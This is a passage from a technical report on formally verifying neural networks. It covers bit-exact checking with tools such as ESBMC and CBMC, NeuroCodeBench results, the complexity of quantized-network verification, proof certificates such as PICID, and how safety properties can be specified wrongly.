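*QNNVerifier* (Song, Manino and colleagues, 2021) packages the method as an open-source tool. The tool converts a network from common formats into C, calculates ranges for the neurons, inserts lookup tables with an error of at most 0.002 and runs ESBMC. If ESBMC finds a violation, the user can retrain the network or choose another number format.

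A proof for one number format doesn't guarantee that the property holds in another, because the verdict can change with the number of bits. Sena and colleagues found an iris property that held with 6 bits, failed with 7, held with 8, failed with 9 to 11, and held from 12 to 32. They think such properties lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, where any small change can change the result.

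ESBMC finished checking one property on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, while Marabou timed out on 13. But ESBMC checked versions of the networks that used a 32-bit fixed-point format, with 28 bits for the sign and whole part and only four for the fraction, so every value was a multiple of 1/16. The comparison therefore doesn't show that checking code is as fast as checking the exact network.

Later tests were more sobering. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, collected 607 properties in C code, and found that software verifiers struggled to give correct answers. The 2025 version has 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct answers are known in advance for most of them, for instance because the researchers tried every possible 32-bit input. Eight tools had 15 minutes of processor time per program:

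| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 false alarms |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 false alarms |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 false proofs |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 false alarms |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

Manino and colleagues work on ESBMC, but they ran it unmodified. On average, the tools solved 42% of the single-layer problems but less than 10% of the problems in each whole-network category. ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems about one family of networks, and most of those 16 involved networks with layers of only four neurons.

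The benchmark includes recurrent networks with tanh or a similar function, unrolled over one to four steps. These networks are the closest match to the systems in this report. ESBMC solved none of the 80 problems, and CBMC gave 36 correct answers and 24 wrong ones.

Many of the false alarms came from mathematical functions such as exp, whose code the tools didn't have. Supplying that code removed almost all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs, but CPAChecker and PeSCo then began giving mostly wrong answers.

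### Why exact bits are harder

Bit-exact verification may be harder in principle as well as in practice. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the property can contain logical operations on bit vectors. The best known upper bound is nondeterministic exponential time. Verifying ReLU networks with exact real numbers and linear properties is only NP-complete.

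The proof depends on writing the number of bits in binary, where a few symbols can declare a number with a million bits. A single neuron can therefore hold a whole truth table, with one bit for each combination of values. The network can then encode logical statements that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". Deciding such statements is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

Real devices use 8 or 16 bits, and for any fixed width a computer can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network. This puts the problem in NP, so the theorem doesn't fully explain why current tools are slow. Henzinger and colleagues also note that most practical properties are linear inequalities, which don't need the full logic their theorem allows.

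To speed up solving, they first calculate a range for every neuron and then simplify the formula in three ways:

- They remove the cases of an activation function that can't occur within the neuron's range.
- They give each variable only as many bits as its range requires.
- They reuse multiplications. For example, 6x is 3x with its bits shifted one place to the left.

A test of the new method used a digit classifier with about 52,650 parameters and 6-bit numbers to check whether small changes to the pixels could alter the classifier's answer. The median time fell from 8,803 seconds to 5 seconds. Part of this speedup came from a newer SAT solver, which cut the time to 2,798 seconds without the simplifications. For the largest pixel changes, the new method solved 54 of 97 problems, while the old encoding solved only one, even with the newer solver.

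Removing impossible cases brought most of the benefit. Without this step, the number of problems solved across all sizes of change fell from 318 to 88. Leaving out either of the other two simplifications barely changed the number.

### Checking the solver's answer

Verifiers are large programs, and their bugs can go unnoticed for years. ESBMC's versions from 2022 and 2023 wrongly declared many programs in the benchmark safe. Manino and colleagues traced this to a bug in its implementation of k-induction that nobody had discovered until the first benchmark appeared. The number of wrong answers fell from 295 to zero in 2024, rose to ten in 2025 and returned to zero in 2026.

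Running the network is enough to confirm a violation, but confirming an UNSAT answer requires a certificate, a record of the proof that an independent program can check. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that checking certificates is worthwhile only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and gives strong guarantees. Marabou's built-in checker does not meet the second condition because, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), it uses floating-point arithmetic.

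*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a SAT solver that records its reasoning steps. It merges the records from both into one proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and a separate program called Carcara checks that proof with exact arithmetic. The arithmetic part of the proof uses the weighted sums described in the third section.

More than 99% of the proofs passed, but Carcara rejected two of PICID's proofs on a group of networks with 64 to 198 neurons. In another case, PICID returned UNSAT although a violation existed, but its proof had a marked gap at the steps PICID couldn't justify. Without certificates, all three results would have looked like ordinary proofs of safety.

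Certificates take time to produce and check, and they limit which methods a verifier can use. With 16 processor cores, PICID proved 110 ACAS Xu queries in 618 seconds each on average, and Carcara then took 1,014 seconds per proof to check them on one core. NeuralSAT, which uses faster bounding methods, proved 135 queries in 76 seconds each, but only 58 of those results had a proof that passed a check. The other proofs were never generated or exhausted the checker's resources. The checker also relies on floating-point arithmetic.

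Two projects try to make certificates smaller. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the final result doesn't need, and PICID uses a version of this method. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) splits the certificate in two. One part proves the property for a simplified network, and the other proves that this network covers everything the original can do. This work was still in progress in 2025.

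PICID handles only ReLU networks, and support for curved activation functions is future work. Networks with curved activations are harder to certify because the checker must also verify facts about the curves. To confirm that h can't exceed 0.65 within two steps in the one-neuron network, it would have to verify that tanh(0.5) is at most 0.463 and tanh(0.7315) is at most 0.625. Both are easy to prove with a few terms of a series, but a proof about a large network needs thousands of such facts. The 2014 proof checker for interval solvers had the same difficulty. Linearizing solvers may be easier to certify, since each tangent or secant is one short statement about a curve and the rest is linear arithmetic.

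Even a perfect certificate for the network is only one part of a proof about the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to use a proof assistant to connect results about a network to a proof about the system around it, but importing the solver's certificate is still future work.

### What the property leaves out

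A proof covers only the inputs, dynamics and unsafe states that someone wrote down. In the one-neuron network, h never exceeds 0.70 if every input is at most 0.5. But if a badly calibrated sensor sends 0.52 five times in a row, h reaches 0.701.

A more general formula can guard against differences between the model and the deployed system. The mass of the pole can be a variable with a range instead of a fixed number, and each step can include an unknown gust of wind within stated limits. The proof then covers every value in those ranges, but the solver has to handle more variables. During use, a monitor can check that the inputs stay within their stated ranges and switch to a backup controller when they don't.

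Assumptions can also be too strict. If they contradict each other, for example by requiring an input to be both above 0.5 and below 0.4, no run satisfies them and every property holds trivially. A simple test is to remove the unsafe condition from the BMC formula and solve it again. The answer should be SAT, because at least one run of the system must satisfy the assumptions.

Mistakes of the opposite kind are harder to notice. The Reluplex paper gives a condition that is supposed to force a network's input to be close to 0 or 1:

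ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε

Manino and colleagues noticed that every x between 0 and 1 satisfies the formula when ε is small. At x = 0.5, for instance, both terms are 0. A solver can't detect this kind of error, because the formula is valid but doesn't mean what its authors intended.

The unsafe set can be incomplete too. A proof that the pole stays upright doesn't rule out the cart hitting the end of its rail, unless that is included in the formula as an unsafe state. For image classifiers, the usual property is that small changes to an image don't change the predicted class, and a network can satisfy it while misclassifying the original image with high confidence.
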